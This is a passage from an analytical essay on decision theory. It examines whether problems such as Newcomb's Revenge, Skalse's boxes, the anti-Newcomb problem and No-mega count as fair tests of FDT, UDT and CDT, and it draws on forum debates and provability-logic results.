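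When readers answered that Newcomb's predictor has no interest in anyone's theory, the poster changed the case. The mind reader now spares people whose theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and kicks everyone else. If the mind reader would also spare someone who one-boxes out of superstition, the outcome depends on the person's choice in Newcomb's problem, and the case becomes a whole-policy problem. It then resembles the case in which the mind reader pays Newcomb two-boxers, except that it favors one-boxers.

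### Newcomb's Revenge

Someone can design a decision problem that punishes people for behaving rationally in a different problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not count this against a theory. They point out that a game that punishes everyone who would take $100 in some other problem is no evidence against a theory that recommends taking the $100. People have kept raising such cases. In 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used one against FDT, in which a predictor fills a box with $1,000,000 only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

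Newcomb's Revenge, the case that Schwarz used to test dispositions, adds a choice of boxes. An earlier forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, describes the same case as the "Inverse Newcomb's Problem". The payoffs are:

| | Agent would one-box in Newcomb's problem | Agent would two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box in Revenge | $0 | $1,000,000 |
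| Takes both boxes in Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Every agent takes both boxes in Revenge, so CDT agents come out $1,000,000 ahead if FDT agents would one-box in Newcomb's problem.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, disputes that FDT agents would one-box there. It allows predictors to simulate an agent perfectly but not to look up her theory, and requires that she know everything about her situation in advance, including which simulations she might be in. Suppose the demon in Revenge predicts by running a copy of the agent and showing it Newcomb's boxes. The copy and the original see different things, so they can choose differently. If the copy knows its choice will determine what the original finds in Revenge, it two-boxes. The original also takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, as a CDT agent would. The FDT agent loses only if the copy wrongly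 believes it is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

If predictors may deceive the copy in this way, someone can design a problem that uses the same trick against CDT. The post's example is Newcomb's Apology, in which the million goes to people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents then get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000.

One reader objected that a copy with all this information would be useless to the demon, which wants to know what the agent would do in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. A copy that sees Newcomb's boxes and knows that the original is facing Revenge can infer that it is the copy, so its choice shows nothing about the ordinary case. The reply was that the copy only has to know that it might be a simulation, and the original has to be equally unsure whether it is one.

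That answer has a drawback, which the same discussion illustrates with a small Newcomb's problem, with amounts of $1 and $1,000, and a large Revenge, with amounts of $1 million and $1 billion. An FDT agent who thinks either might be real, and cares equally about both, will two-box in the small problem to protect the billion. FDT therefore has no answer to Newcomb's problem taken alone, because the answer depends on which other problems the agent thinks possible and how much weight she gives them.

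The demon also probably doesn't have to deceive anyone. It might work out what the agent would do by studying her, without running a copy that could hold false beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares require accurate beliefs so that a theory isn't blamed for bad information. For example, an agent who is wrongly 99.9% sure that she can fool Newcomb's predictor should take both boxes, and she will leave with $1,000 whatever her theory. But the agent in Revenge knows exactly which problem she is in. She loses because the demon pays her according to what she would do if she had no reason to think about Revenge. A rule about accurate beliefs excludes the case only if it also covers the beliefs she would have had in that other situation.

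The restriction to "the dilemma at hand" excludes Revenge, but it is easy to get around. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent will play Newcomb's problem or Revenge. She knows this beforehand and learns the result before she chooses. Assume the predictors are infallible. If she would one-box in Newcomb's problem, her average payoff is 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500. If she would two-box, it is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000. Her choice in Newcomb's problem is now part of the dilemma at hand, so the combined game is fair by the draft's definition. An FDT agent choosing a policy would two-box and do as well as a CDT agent.

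*Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* makes a similar comparison with agents who play both games. It gives the CDT agent a total of $1,002,000 and the FDT agent $1,001,000, and counts the difference in CDT's favor. But the FDT agent gets less only because she one-boxes as if Revenge were not coming. As a commenter on the post points out, an FDT agent who knew about Revenge would two-box in the ordinary problem. The totals would then be equal.

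An FDT agent therefore loses nothing to Revenge if she allows for it in advance and gives it enough weight. If she first hears of it while standing in front of the boxes, she loses a million dollars. Whether that loss counts against her theory depends on whether we describe the two games as one problem or two.

### Does the definition favour FDT?

Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way as the single-box case, because it too ties the money to the agent's judgement about a decision problem. The Dick Kick'em post argues more bluntly that the predictor must be punishing the agent for her beliefs, not responding to her act, because it fills or empties the box before she acts. On this view, the boxes are just a game that comes after the punishment.

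Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers". People who take only box B get the million even if they do so because they dislike touching transparent boxes or feel they don't deserve a guaranteed payout. This is true even though the predictor moves first. One reply to the Dick Kick'em post compares the predictor to police who arrest a man for making death threats. He has only spoken so far, but they arrest him for what they expect him to do. By contrast, police who arrest someone for handing out anti-government brochures are punishing an opinion.

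This reply rests on the distinction between punishing a theory and punishing an act, which does not presuppose FDT. The test is whether an agent's payoff changes when her theory changes but everything she would do stays the same. It changes in the original Dick Kick'em case but not in Newcomb's problem, so the two are not equivalent. But it also doesn't change in Newcomb's Revenge, the case that Bentham's Bulldog used, where the demon pays anyone who would two-box in the original problem, for whatever reason. The distinction therefore answers the Dick Kick'em post but does not exclude Newcomb's Revenge.

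To exclude Revenge, FDT's defenders have to say why a fair problem should not depend on another problem. In the discussion of the Inverse Newcomb's Problem, one commenter suggested that a fair problem should be self-contained. We can describe Newcomb's problem completely by listing the agent's options and what happens after each, but to describe Revenge, we have to mention Newcomb's problem. A commenter who found Revenge "cheaty" did not feel that way about counterfactual mugging, perhaps because its payoff depends on what the agent would have done if the same problem had gone differently. Self-containment explains this intuition, but it gives no reason to exclude the combined game with the coin. The commenter who proposed it accepts that a larger game containing Newcomb's problem is legitimate.

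Schwarz objects that the word "depends" is ambiguous in the definition of a fair problem. If an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT will often outperform FDT in fair problems. CDT's defenders read the word differently and say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT.

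Yudkowsky and Soares count the smoking lesion problem against EDT, but whether the agent survives depends mostly on the lesion, which is neither a choice nor a prediction of one. In 2010 Yudkowsky discussed a similar case, in which a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses. He said that people with the gene do worse because the problem treats them differently, and that this does not reflect on their rationality. He and Soares could answer that a lesion is bad luck, which can strike people whatever their theory and is allowed in a fair problem, and that the EDT agent gives up $1,000 for nothing. But CDT's defenders want to treat the contents of box B in Newcomb's problem as luck too. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse, because the predictor models the agent's decision procedure and a lesion does not. This difference is real, but FDT is the theory that makes it decisive, so a definition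 of fairness that relies on it cannot be neutral between FDT and its rivals.

When a problem penalizes agents for following a particular theory, the theory's defenders can propose a more modest standard, on which the theory succeeds if its agents do as well as their position allows. Suppose that CDT agents get a billion dollars just for turning up at Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent can't get the billion whatever she does, but she can still leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. A comment under Schwarz's post makes this argument about someone who sets out to punish FDT agents, saying that a theory can improve an agent's decisions but can't change which theory she started with.

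Judging an agent only against the best its position allowed seems reasonable, and it would protect CDT as well. Rachel, Joyce's two-boxer, says that $1,000 was the most she could have got. FDT's defenders think she could have had the million by being someone who refuses the $1,000, and they regard that as up to her. CDT's defenders do not, so the two sides disagree about what her position allowed. The standard also can't be used to compare agents with one another, which is why people wanted to look at payoffs.

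A better argument for FDT's definition is that its class of fair problems contains CDT's. FDT agrees with CDT when everything correlated with an act is an effect of it, so FDT agents should do at least as well as CDT agents in the act-only problems that suit CDT, and they do better in Newcomb's problem. If that is right, FDT's defenders have not just picked the class in which their theory does well. But by the same argument, a theory that did best in all whole-policy problems would have an even better claim than FDT, and those problems include Newcomb's Revenge and No-mega, where the best policy depends on the agent's prior.

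## Fair problems built to defeat a chosen theory

The anti-predictor objection survives even if we ignore every problem in which an agent's payoff depends on her theory or on her choices in some other problem. That restriction rules out Newcomb's Revenge and the mind readers who pay people for following CDT. But for any decision theory, someone can design a problem that satisfies the restriction and still leaves the theory's followers poorer than followers of a rival theory.

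### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse's boxes are the simplest example. The agent takes either a transparent box with $1,000 in it or an opaque box, which holds $2,000 if the targeted theory, XDT, forbids taking it and nothing otherwise. The agent knows this rule. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three possibilities:

| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT's follower gets | A rival can get |
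|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box, or a random choice between them | $0 | $1,000 or less | $1,000 |

The last row covers theories that let their followers randomize. A follower who takes the opaque box with probability p averages $1,000 × (1 − p), so deciding by a coin toss earns her $500 on average, while the rival takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. If XDT also permits taking the transparent box for certain, some of its followers will match the rival. But their success isn't due to XDT, because it also permits them to choose in ways that earn less.

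XDT's defenders could patch the theory by adding an instruction to take the transparent box in this problem. The patched theory, XDT+, does as well as any other with the original boxes, but it loses when someone fills a new pair according to what XDT+ permits. (Skalse has the patched theory recommend the opaque box, which must be a slip, because by his own rule that box is empty.)

A theory could avoid defeat in the table only by permitting no option. Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism does this in some problems, because it permits only options that would still look best to an agent who had settled on them. Skalse does not count a theory that sometimes permits nothing as satisfactory, and he notes that refined versions of ratificationism always permit something.

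The advice of a theory like UDT depends on the agent's prior, so to target such a theory, Skalse includes the prior in the rule. The opaque box now holds $2,000 if the theory forbids agents with that particular prior to take it. A UDT agent therefore cannot protect herself by choosing her prior well, since someone can design the boxes to target UDT combined with whatever prior she chose. A prior over environments can make such boxes too improbable to affect a theory's average much, but an agent who meets them will still lose.

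### Two replies on XDT's behalf

XDT's followers cannot say, as Joyce's two-boxer Rachel did, that they took as much money as they could have, because a follower who takes the transparent box leaves behind $2,000 she could have taken.

They might say instead that the two agents are in different epistemic states. An agent who knows that she follows XDT treats her own choice as evidence about what XDT permits. Taking the opaque box would be evidence for her that XDT permits taking it, and so that the box is empty. Her rival's choice gives him no evidence about XDT.

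Skalse distinguishes three ways two decision situations can match. They match physically if the same acts have the same consequences and utilities, experientially if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. The situations of XDT's follower and her rival match physically and experientially, but not epistemically. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations match in all three ways, Skalse's boxes do not show that any theory outperforms XDT.

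This reply would weaken one-boxers' own argument from wealth, for much the same reason that Weatherson gave against Ahmed. Convinced one-boxers and convinced two-boxers also start with different beliefs about what is in Newcomb's opaque box, so one-boxers could compare their wealth only with that of people who cannot predict their own choices.

Another reply is that XDT gives the right advice even though its followers end up poorer, just as it isn't rational to buy a lottery ticket even if the ticket happens to win. Skalse points out that the comparison is imperfect, because a ticket buyer doesn't know the winning number, while this agent has information that logically settles what is in the box. A better argument for XDT's advice is that its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box, so XDT does as well as it can.

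But the rival who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory the chooser already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying the two agents face different problems.

The argument also takes into account how XDT's advice affects what the agent finds in the box. Anyone who reasons this way about Skalse's boxes should presumably reason the same way about Newcomb's, where a theory that recommends one-boxing gets its followers a million dollars. One-boxers can accept that, but CDT's defenders would have to explain why the contents of the box may vary with a theory's advice in one case and not in the other.

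### Two problems for timeless decision theory

Similar problems had appeared on LessWrong almost a decade earlier. In 2012, the user drnickbone posted *Problematic Problems for TDT*, about timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT. The post sets aside the obviously unfair case in which Omega leaves box B empty for anyone it detects running TDT, then describes two cases in which Omega ignores the player's theory.

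In one such problem, Omega offers the usual two boxes and announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put the million in box B if the simulated agent one-boxed and left the box empty if the simulated agent two-boxed. A TDT player reasons that she and the simulated agent will choose alike, so she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. Anyone else can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Box A could hold up to a million dollars, so the others could earn up to twice as much as the TDT player.

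This design works only against theories that recommend one-boxing. If Omega simulated a CDT agent, that agent would two-box, box B would be empty, and a CDT player would get $1,000, the most any player could get.

In the other case, the player may take one of ten boxes. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega used the one with the lowest number. The least likely of ten boxes cannot have a probability above 10%, so a TDT agent can do no better than to choose each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie and the money goes into box 1. The TDT player has a 10% chance of getting it, while anyone else can work out where the money is and take box 1. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player's chance would be 0.1%, and the others would still be certain to win.

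Some readers replied that TDT agents face a different problem from other agents. Omega makes its announcement to the simulated agent too, so a TDT agent who hears it cannot tell whether she is the player or the simulation, while a CDT agent knows she is the player. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the kind of agent she is, not anything she decides.

That reply weakens the case for one-boxing less than the general appeal to epistemic states does. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating whoever is about to play, one-boxers and two-boxers are equally unable to rule out being the simulation, so it is still fair to compare them. But the reply doesn't work against a variant from the same discussion. Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, so followers of both theories have the same chance of being simulated. Box B is full only on tails,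 so a TDT player, who one-boxes, averages $500,000, while a CDT player, who two-boxes, averages $501,000.

The TDT player could not have done better by two-boxing, since box B would then have been empty every time and both players would have got $1,000. One commenter argued that the CDT player is making the mistake and merely suffers less for it. If CDT agents also one-boxed, everyone would get a million. So a theory may give its followers the best result open to them and still leave them slightly poorer than agents who choose badly, because those agents profit from the followers' good choices.

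Other readers looked for a way to let TDT agents win. Suppose that two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a comment in the code that gives each its name, and that Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Bob can see that the simulated program wasn't his own, conclude that it one-boxed, and safely take both boxes. Drnickbone objected that programs that use such tiny differences to treat their choices as independent might stop cooperating with one another in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Drnickbone also pointed out that Alice still loses. Every variant of TDT has a problem in which Omega simulates exactly that variant, so no single version does best in all fair problems.

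The first difficulty may be avoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program that differs from their own only by a comment, so their positions are symmetrical and they could still reason alike. With Omega's boxes, only Alice sees an exact copy of herself. The second difficulty seems to have no comparable answer.

### The anti-Newcomb problem and its designer

Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark, described what she called the UDT anti-Newcomb problem in *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), and later added a link to drnickbone's version. Omega fills the boxes by the usual Newcomb rule, except that it simulates a UDT agent regardless of who is playing. UDT agents one-box and get $1,000,000, while CDT agents two-box and get $1,001,000. A UDT agent that expected this problem would want to rewrite itself to follow another theory.

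Kosoy saw this as a flaw in how a UDT agent identifies itself, not as an argument for CDT. The agent identifies itself by its source code alone, so it counts Omega's simulation as itself. A programmer who builds an AI to run inside a particular robot knows where it is, and has no reason to let it think it might be elsewhere. She proposed that an agent should also take into account where it came from, and choose as its designer would have wanted.

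She then asked what would happen if Omega simulated an agent that followed the correct decision theory, whatever that is. She called this theory XDT too. She answered that XDT agents should take both boxes and leave with $1,000. The simulated agent also takes both, so box B is empty whichever agent plays, and a player who took only box B would get nothing. Since no agent can earn more than $1,000, a designer would lose nothing by building an XDT agent.

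A commenter called Manfred thought that XDT agents should one-box. He reasoned that an XDT agent's choice settles what the simulation does, so the agent gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000. In his view XDT loses in some sense either way, since agents who take the million earn less than a CDT agent would, and agents who take the $1,000 choose it over a million. Kosoy replied that by "the correct theory" she meant the one a rational designer should build. She and Manfred agreed about the amounts but disagreed about whether to regard the simulated choice as already fixed.

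Newcomb's problem is still a useful test when we judge a theory from its designer's position. A designer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it should build a one-boxer, and CDT's defenders agree. People who defend XDT from the designer's position can therefore argue that one-boxers are better designed, but they need a further argument that one-boxing is the right act.

Taking the designer's position doesn't protect a theory from Skalse's boxes either. A designer who knew this problem was coming would build the rival, because the rival leaves with $1,000 more. Kosoy recognized that such problems exist and gave her own example, in which Omega simulates XDT and penalizes the player for making the same choice. If XDT always makes the same choice in a given problem, its followers are always penalized.

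### Private randomness

Kosoy responded to her own example by giving agents a source of random numbers that Omega cannot foresee. If XDT chooses among the options with equal probabilities, every player has the same chance of matching the simulated choice, so XDT's followers do as well as anyone.

Another commenter pointed out that Omega could predict an agent's probabilities instead of her choice, and penalize her for those. Kosoy thought an agent could avoid a penalty attached to a fixed set of probabilities by using different ones. The problem is harder if Omega runs copies of the agent to measure her probabilities, does the same with XDT, and penalizes the agent if the two sets are close. For this case, Kosoy suggested that the designer give the agent a random password, which all copies of the agent share but Omega cannot use. The copies could then coordinate on a choice that Omega's separate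 simulation of XDT would match only by luck. The commenter objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy answered that the remaining problems still include Newcomb's.

Private randomness also creates a difficulty for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor can tell how likely an agent is to one-box but not how her random choice will come out, and fills box B whenever one-boxing is the more likely option. An agent who one-boxes with 51% probability will always find the million, and 49% of the time she will take the extra $1,000 too. She averages $1,000,490, while an agent who reliably one-boxes gets $1,000,000. Nozick's version has a footnote, which Yudkowsky dropped, that would block this by leaving the box empty for people who randomize. Anyone who allows private randomness has to restore a similar rule or accept that always one-boxing isn't the best policy.

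Randomizing doesn't help in the other cases. In Skalse's boxes, it only gives agents who follow XDT a chance of getting the empty box. In the ten-box problem, TDT agents already randomize, and they lose because Omega breaks ties by an announced rule.

### A proof for every modal decision theory

For one large class of theories, a proof in provability logic shows that problems defined by what the theory recommends in them exist, even though such definitions look circular.

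*A primer on provability logic* describes the language. It is ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol, □, where □p means that p is provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The proof uses this language to describe acts, outcomes and theories:

- An agent is a list of statements, one for each act it might take, of which exactly one is true.
- A decision problem is a list of statements, one for each outcome from best to worst, of which exactly one is true. These statements may refer to the agent's acts.
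- A modal decision theory is a list of statements about which act to take. These may refer to the outcomes, but only inside a □. In other words, the theory can use facts about what is provable about its environment, but it cannot run the environment to see what happens.

The restriction in the last item prevents a vicious circle, in which a statement would have to be true exactly when it is false. A statement can be true exactly when it is unprovable, and Kurt Gödel constructed one. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic generalizes this. If a definition refers to the statement it defines only inside a □, some statement satisfies the definition, and any two statements that satisfy it are provably equivalent. Every modal decision theory therefore selects exactly one act in every modal decision problem.

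The proof also needs a definition of fairness, which it calls extensionality. If a and b are the acts of two agents, and P(a) and P(b) are the outcomes they get in problem P, the condition is:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Agents who do the same thing must get the same outcome. This requirement is close to the act-only definition of a fair problem, but it also allows a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the agent's program, because the prediction then always matches the act.

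Take any modal theory T, and suppose there are at least two acts and at least two outcomes. The construction has three steps.

1. Write down a rule that compares two acts, a and b. If they differ, the agent gets the best outcome, and if they are the same, the agent gets the second-best. In symbols, F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b) and F₂(a, b) is a ↔ b. No other outcome ever occurs.
2. Ask what T would do if its own act stood in both places. T refers to outcomes only inside a □, so the fixed-point theorem supplies an answer, B, which satisfies B ↔ T(F(B, B)).
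3. Keep B in the second place permanently and leave the first place open for whichever agent turns up. The finished problem is P(a) = F(a, B).

A follower of T who faces P does B, because B is by construction what T selects when B stands in both places. She therefore gets the second-best outcome, while an agent who does anything else gets the best. The problem is provably fair by the definition above, because the outcome depends only on whether the agent's act is B, not on what is provable about the agent.

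The proof uses only the ranking of the outcomes, so the best outcome could be a million dollars and the second-best nothing. It covers only modal decision theories. These use no probabilities and do not randomize, but they can depend on whether any given statement has a proof, which no ordinary computer can always determine. Skalse's argument is less formal but covers theories that randomize or depend on a prior.

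T's defenders can say that its followers had no better act available. If T had selected another act, B would have been that act too, and a follower's choice would still have matched it. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes between asking whether a different agent would have done better and asking whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. T fails only on the first question.

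In Newcomb's problem, however, one-boxers and CDT's defenders answer the second question differently. The standard used to excuse T therefore counts against two-boxing only for people who already treat the prediction as varying with the act.

### A version of UDT for every fair problem

A more encouraging result concerns modal UDT, a version of UDT in this language. Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and looks for an act for which it can prove "if I take this act, I get this outcome". If it finds one, it takes that act. Otherwise it tries the second-best outcome, and so on down the list. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default act.

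*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that for every provably fair problem, there is a true statement that, when added to the axioms of arithmetic, lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. In a fair problem, each act leads to one outcome, whoever takes it, and the added statement lists these outcomes. Modal UDT can then prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome. Because all its axioms are true, it cannot prove that any act leads to something better.

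Every fair problem has a version of modal UDT that wins it. This is compatible with the construction above, in which every theory loses some fair problem, because no single version has to win them all.

The problem built against plain modal UDT has two acts. Plain modal UDT cannot prove that either act leads to the best outcome, so it takes act 1 and gets the second-best. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it takes act 1, because the proof needs an assumption about the consistency of arithmetic that does not follow from the axioms. If we add a strong enough consistency axiom, the new version of modal UDT can prove that the old one takes act 1, so it takes act 2 and gets the best outcome. But the new version is a different theory, and the same construction produces a problem that defeats it.

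*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger result that Paul Christiano suggested. Modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival in a provably fair problem if its axioms are strong enough to prove which act the rival takes and what outcome follows. Since the problem is fair, the same act would bring modal UDT the same outcome, so it either takes the rival's act or has already found something at least as good. A comment on the post adds that a sufficiently strong consistency axiom is always enough, so there is no need for a special axiom for each problem.

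This suggests that the winner in these problems has merely had more computing time. To beat a UDT agent in the simulation problem, a CDT agent has to think for longer, because it must work out what the UDT agent will do. If someone told the UDT agent what the CDT agent was going to choose, it could do just as well. On this view, the winner only has information that the loser lacks and is no wiser.

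Of all the replies, this one weakens Newcomb's problem least as an argument against CDT. A CDT agent already knows that one-boxers get a million dollars, and neither more time nor more information would change her choice, so one-boxers can use this reply to excuse their own losses without excusing hers. But the reply doesn't cover every case. The winner need not have computed anything, since a program that takes act 2 in every problem, without looking at it, beats plain modal UDT in the example above. And in Skalse's boxes, an agent who can work out XDT's advice in time to follow it can also work out what is in the opaque box.

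The optimality result applies only to provably fair problems, a limit that matters more for Newcomb-like cases. Many predictors would try to prove something about the agent's program rather than run it, and the outcome may then depend on what is provable as well as on what the agent does. Suppose act 2 always brings the second-best outcome. Act 1 brings the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent will not take act 1, in which case it brings the worst. A program that always takes act 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with the ordinary axioms proves that taking act 1 would bring it the worst outcome, so it takes act 2.

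Strengthening the axioms as the search goes on does not always help. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of modal UDT that does this, in environments that use a stronger set of axioms to predict the agent. This version can still do worse than an agent that always takes the same act.

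## The predictor that pays those who refuse in counterfactual mugging

No-mega pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to give Omega $100 in counterfactual mugging, and nothing to anyone who would pay. It therefore penalizes the choice UDT is best known for recommending, whereas Skalse's boxes penalize the followers of one chosen theory.

Caspian, a commenter on Nesov's original post, described No-mega, a completely trustworthy predictor that appears to the agent, explains counterfactual mugging, and predicts what she would have done if Omega had appeared instead and asked her for the money. It asks her no questions and offers her no choices. Yudkowsky answered that he would get No-mega's $10,000 only if it predicted what he would do if he knew about No-mega, since otherwise he would have no reason to refuse Omega.

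Caspian's second case removes that doubt, because the agent knows about both beings in advance. She has a magic box with a probability written on it. When she opens the box, No-mega comes out with that probability. Otherwise Omega comes out, tosses a fair coin and plays counterfactual mugging with her. She can commit to a policy before she opens the box.

### The calculation

Let p be the agent's prior probability of meeting Omega and q her prior probability of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 against Omega, as before, and nothing against No-mega, so its value is 4,950p. A policy of refusing earns her nothing from Omega and $10,000 from No-mega, so its value is 10,000q. A UDT agent therefore pays only if

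4,950p > 10,000q, or equivalently q/p < 0.495.

So refusing is the better policy even if No-mega is only half as likely as Omega. If the agent is certain to meet one or the other, p and q add up to 1, and she should pay only if p is above about 0.669:

| Weight on Omega | Weight on No-mega | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.669 | 0.331 | about $3,311 | about $3,311 |
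| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | $495 | $9,000 |

One commenter calculated the threshold for No-mega in Caspian's case as 9/29, or about 31%, but mistakenly entered Omega's $100 as $1,000. The correct threshold is about 33%.

A later forum post used the same reasoning to argue that a UDT agent should refuse to pay. Its author found many of the arguments for paying persuasive but still felt that giving away $100 for nothing could not count as winning. The post gives Omega and No-mega a probability of one half each, as in the third row of the table.

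Giving Omega and No-mega equal weights is an assumption, and the author admits that Omega somehow seems more likely to exist, perhaps because it is simpler. The agent still can't ignore No-mega for being absurdly improbable, because Omega is too, and only the ratio of their probabilities matters. The ratio at which she should pay Omega depends on how much No-mega pays. If No-mega paid $1,000,000 to people who would refuse Omega, she should pay Omega only if it were more than about 200 times as likely as No-mega.

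The author compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is so large. A standard reply is that another god might reward unbelievers. On this view, someone who decides in advance to pay Omega is betting on meeting Omega and ignoring the possibility of a predictor that pays those who refuse.

### Why meeting Omega may not help

The obvious answer is that the agent has met Omega but not No-mega. One commenter on Nesov's post argued that once Omega is standing in front of her, the probability that Omega exists is about 1, while No-mega still almost certainly does not exist.

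An agent who updated on her observations could say this, but she would also update on the coin and refuse to pay. A UDT agent pays only because she uses the probabilities she had before she saw the coin, when she had not seen Omega either. *Does UDT* really *get counter-factually mugged?* puts this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, she needs a reason not to update on the toss. If she doesn't update at all, she should follow the best policy by her original prior, which may give No-mega plenty of weight.

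Some of UDT's defenders reply that an updateless agent can still respond to what she sees. Suppose she expects to see a sign offering $5 for pressing one of two buttons, and thinks it 75% likely that the sign will name the red button and 25% likely that it will name the green one. If the sign names green, she presses green, although her prior still favors red, because the best policy was always to press whichever button the sign named. What she does on seeing the green sign makes no difference in the cases where she sees the red one. The defender who gave this example thought that meeting Omega works the same way, so that she can influence Omega's behavior but not No-mega's.

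The analogy fails on the point in dispute. No-mega pays the agent for what she would do on meeting Omega, whereas nobody in the red-sign case pays her for what she would do on seeing a green sign. Her response to Omega therefore affects her payoff whether she meets Omega or No-mega, as the post's author pointed out.

Better evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Another forum user imagined two scenarios involving Upsilon, a being like No-mega. In the first, Omega appears, proves that Upsilon doesn't exist, and asks for the money. In the second, Upsilon appears, proves that Omega doesn't exist, and pays the agent if she would have refused in the first scenario. An agent who would be convinced by Omega's proof and pay gets nothing in the second scenario.

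Nesov answered that to reproduce the thought experiment, Omega has to prove that Upsilon is absent from every possible world the agent cares about, or from all but an insignificant few, and not just from the world where she meets Omega. His critic said this would be very hard, because Omega would have to show her that her prior had made Upsilon less likely than Omega all along.

### Which observations to set aside

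Nesov's main reply is that the agent should set aside only the result of the coin toss. He accepts that there was never a time when she knew about Omega's game but not how the coin had landed. She can still construct that state of knowledge by removing the result from what she now knows. It doesn't include No-mega, because the description of the problem doesn't mention one. The coin then has even odds, so paying has an expected value of $4,950.

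He also asked why she should set aside the toss but not the whole thought experiment, and answered that there is no reason. Pure UDT sets aside everything and looks for one policy that covers every eventuality. He defends keeping Omega on the grounds that this leaves the agent with a problem she can solve, and that a UDT agent who notices this will commit to paying. This explains how people reach an answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't give an agent who *can* compare the weights of Omega and No-mega a reason to stop doing so.

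Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT, suggested a similar restriction in comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique of FDT. He proposed judging FDT by expected utility according to the prior "for the decision problem under consideration". MacAskill did not find this standard compelling. Suppose his prior was that he prefers avocado sandwiches, but he has since tasted both and has evidence that he prefers hummus. He should still choose avocado if judged by the prior.

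The sandwich example is not a serious problem for a standard that judges policies. Before tasting anything, his best policy is to taste both and then choose the one he likes better, just as the agent with the buttons should follow the sign. But the example does show that the standard leaves somebody to decide which facts belong to the problem, and so to the prior, and which are evidence the agent receives within it.

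Demski takes up this question in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He says that for Newcomb's problem, we can take the story at face value and use it as the prior. In counterfactual mugging, the story includes the fact that the coin landed tails, yet people give UDT a prior on which heads and tails are equally likely. They are extrapolating from the story to a sensible prior, a step he considers extremely important and worth studying. Anyone who states a problem could avoid the ambiguity by specifying the prior. That would settle the dispute about No-mega for that problem, because the prior would include a weight for No-mega.

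### Does the objection prove too much?

Nesov also argued that the manoeuvre would overturn any thought experiment about an agent who cares about counterfactual outcomes or can commit to a policy in advance. We could reverse or restore a verdict at will by adding a being that pays $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards people for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, or for cooperating. We could then learn nothing about UDT from the usual problems, so he concluded that we should assume there are no such beings.

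The post's author tried to confine the objection to counterfactual mugging, arguing that in Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma, a god who might turn up is a distraction we can ignore. In counterfactual mugging, committing to pay is itself a bet on a god, so the author thought we should ignore that god too and not commit. Nesov replied that expected utility gives no special status to doing nothing, and that the agent should compare the two policies on equal terms. The author accepted this but still thought it unfair to count one god and leave out the others.

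For a UDT agent, the author's distinction doesn't work even for Newcomb's problem, because a mind reader who pays two-boxers can change the agent's policy if her prior gives that mind reader enough weight. So the objection is as general as Nesov says. But someone who raises it might not give it up for this reason, since they may believe that all these verdicts depend on a prior.

A reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* defends the restriction on other grounds. It argues that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory rather than how useful the theory is, so if an anti-mugger affects the result, we should change the thought experiment until it doesn't. That seems reasonable for anyone who wants to find out how UDT treats a branch the agent knows is not actual, but it doesn't tell a real agent what to do. According to the user who invented Upsilon, Nesov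 admitted that he didn't know whether he would pay if he met Omega in real life, because nobody knows whether Omegas outnumber No-megas. Nesov himself commented that a thought experiment stipulates things nobody could credibly expect to observe, such as Omega's complete honesty.

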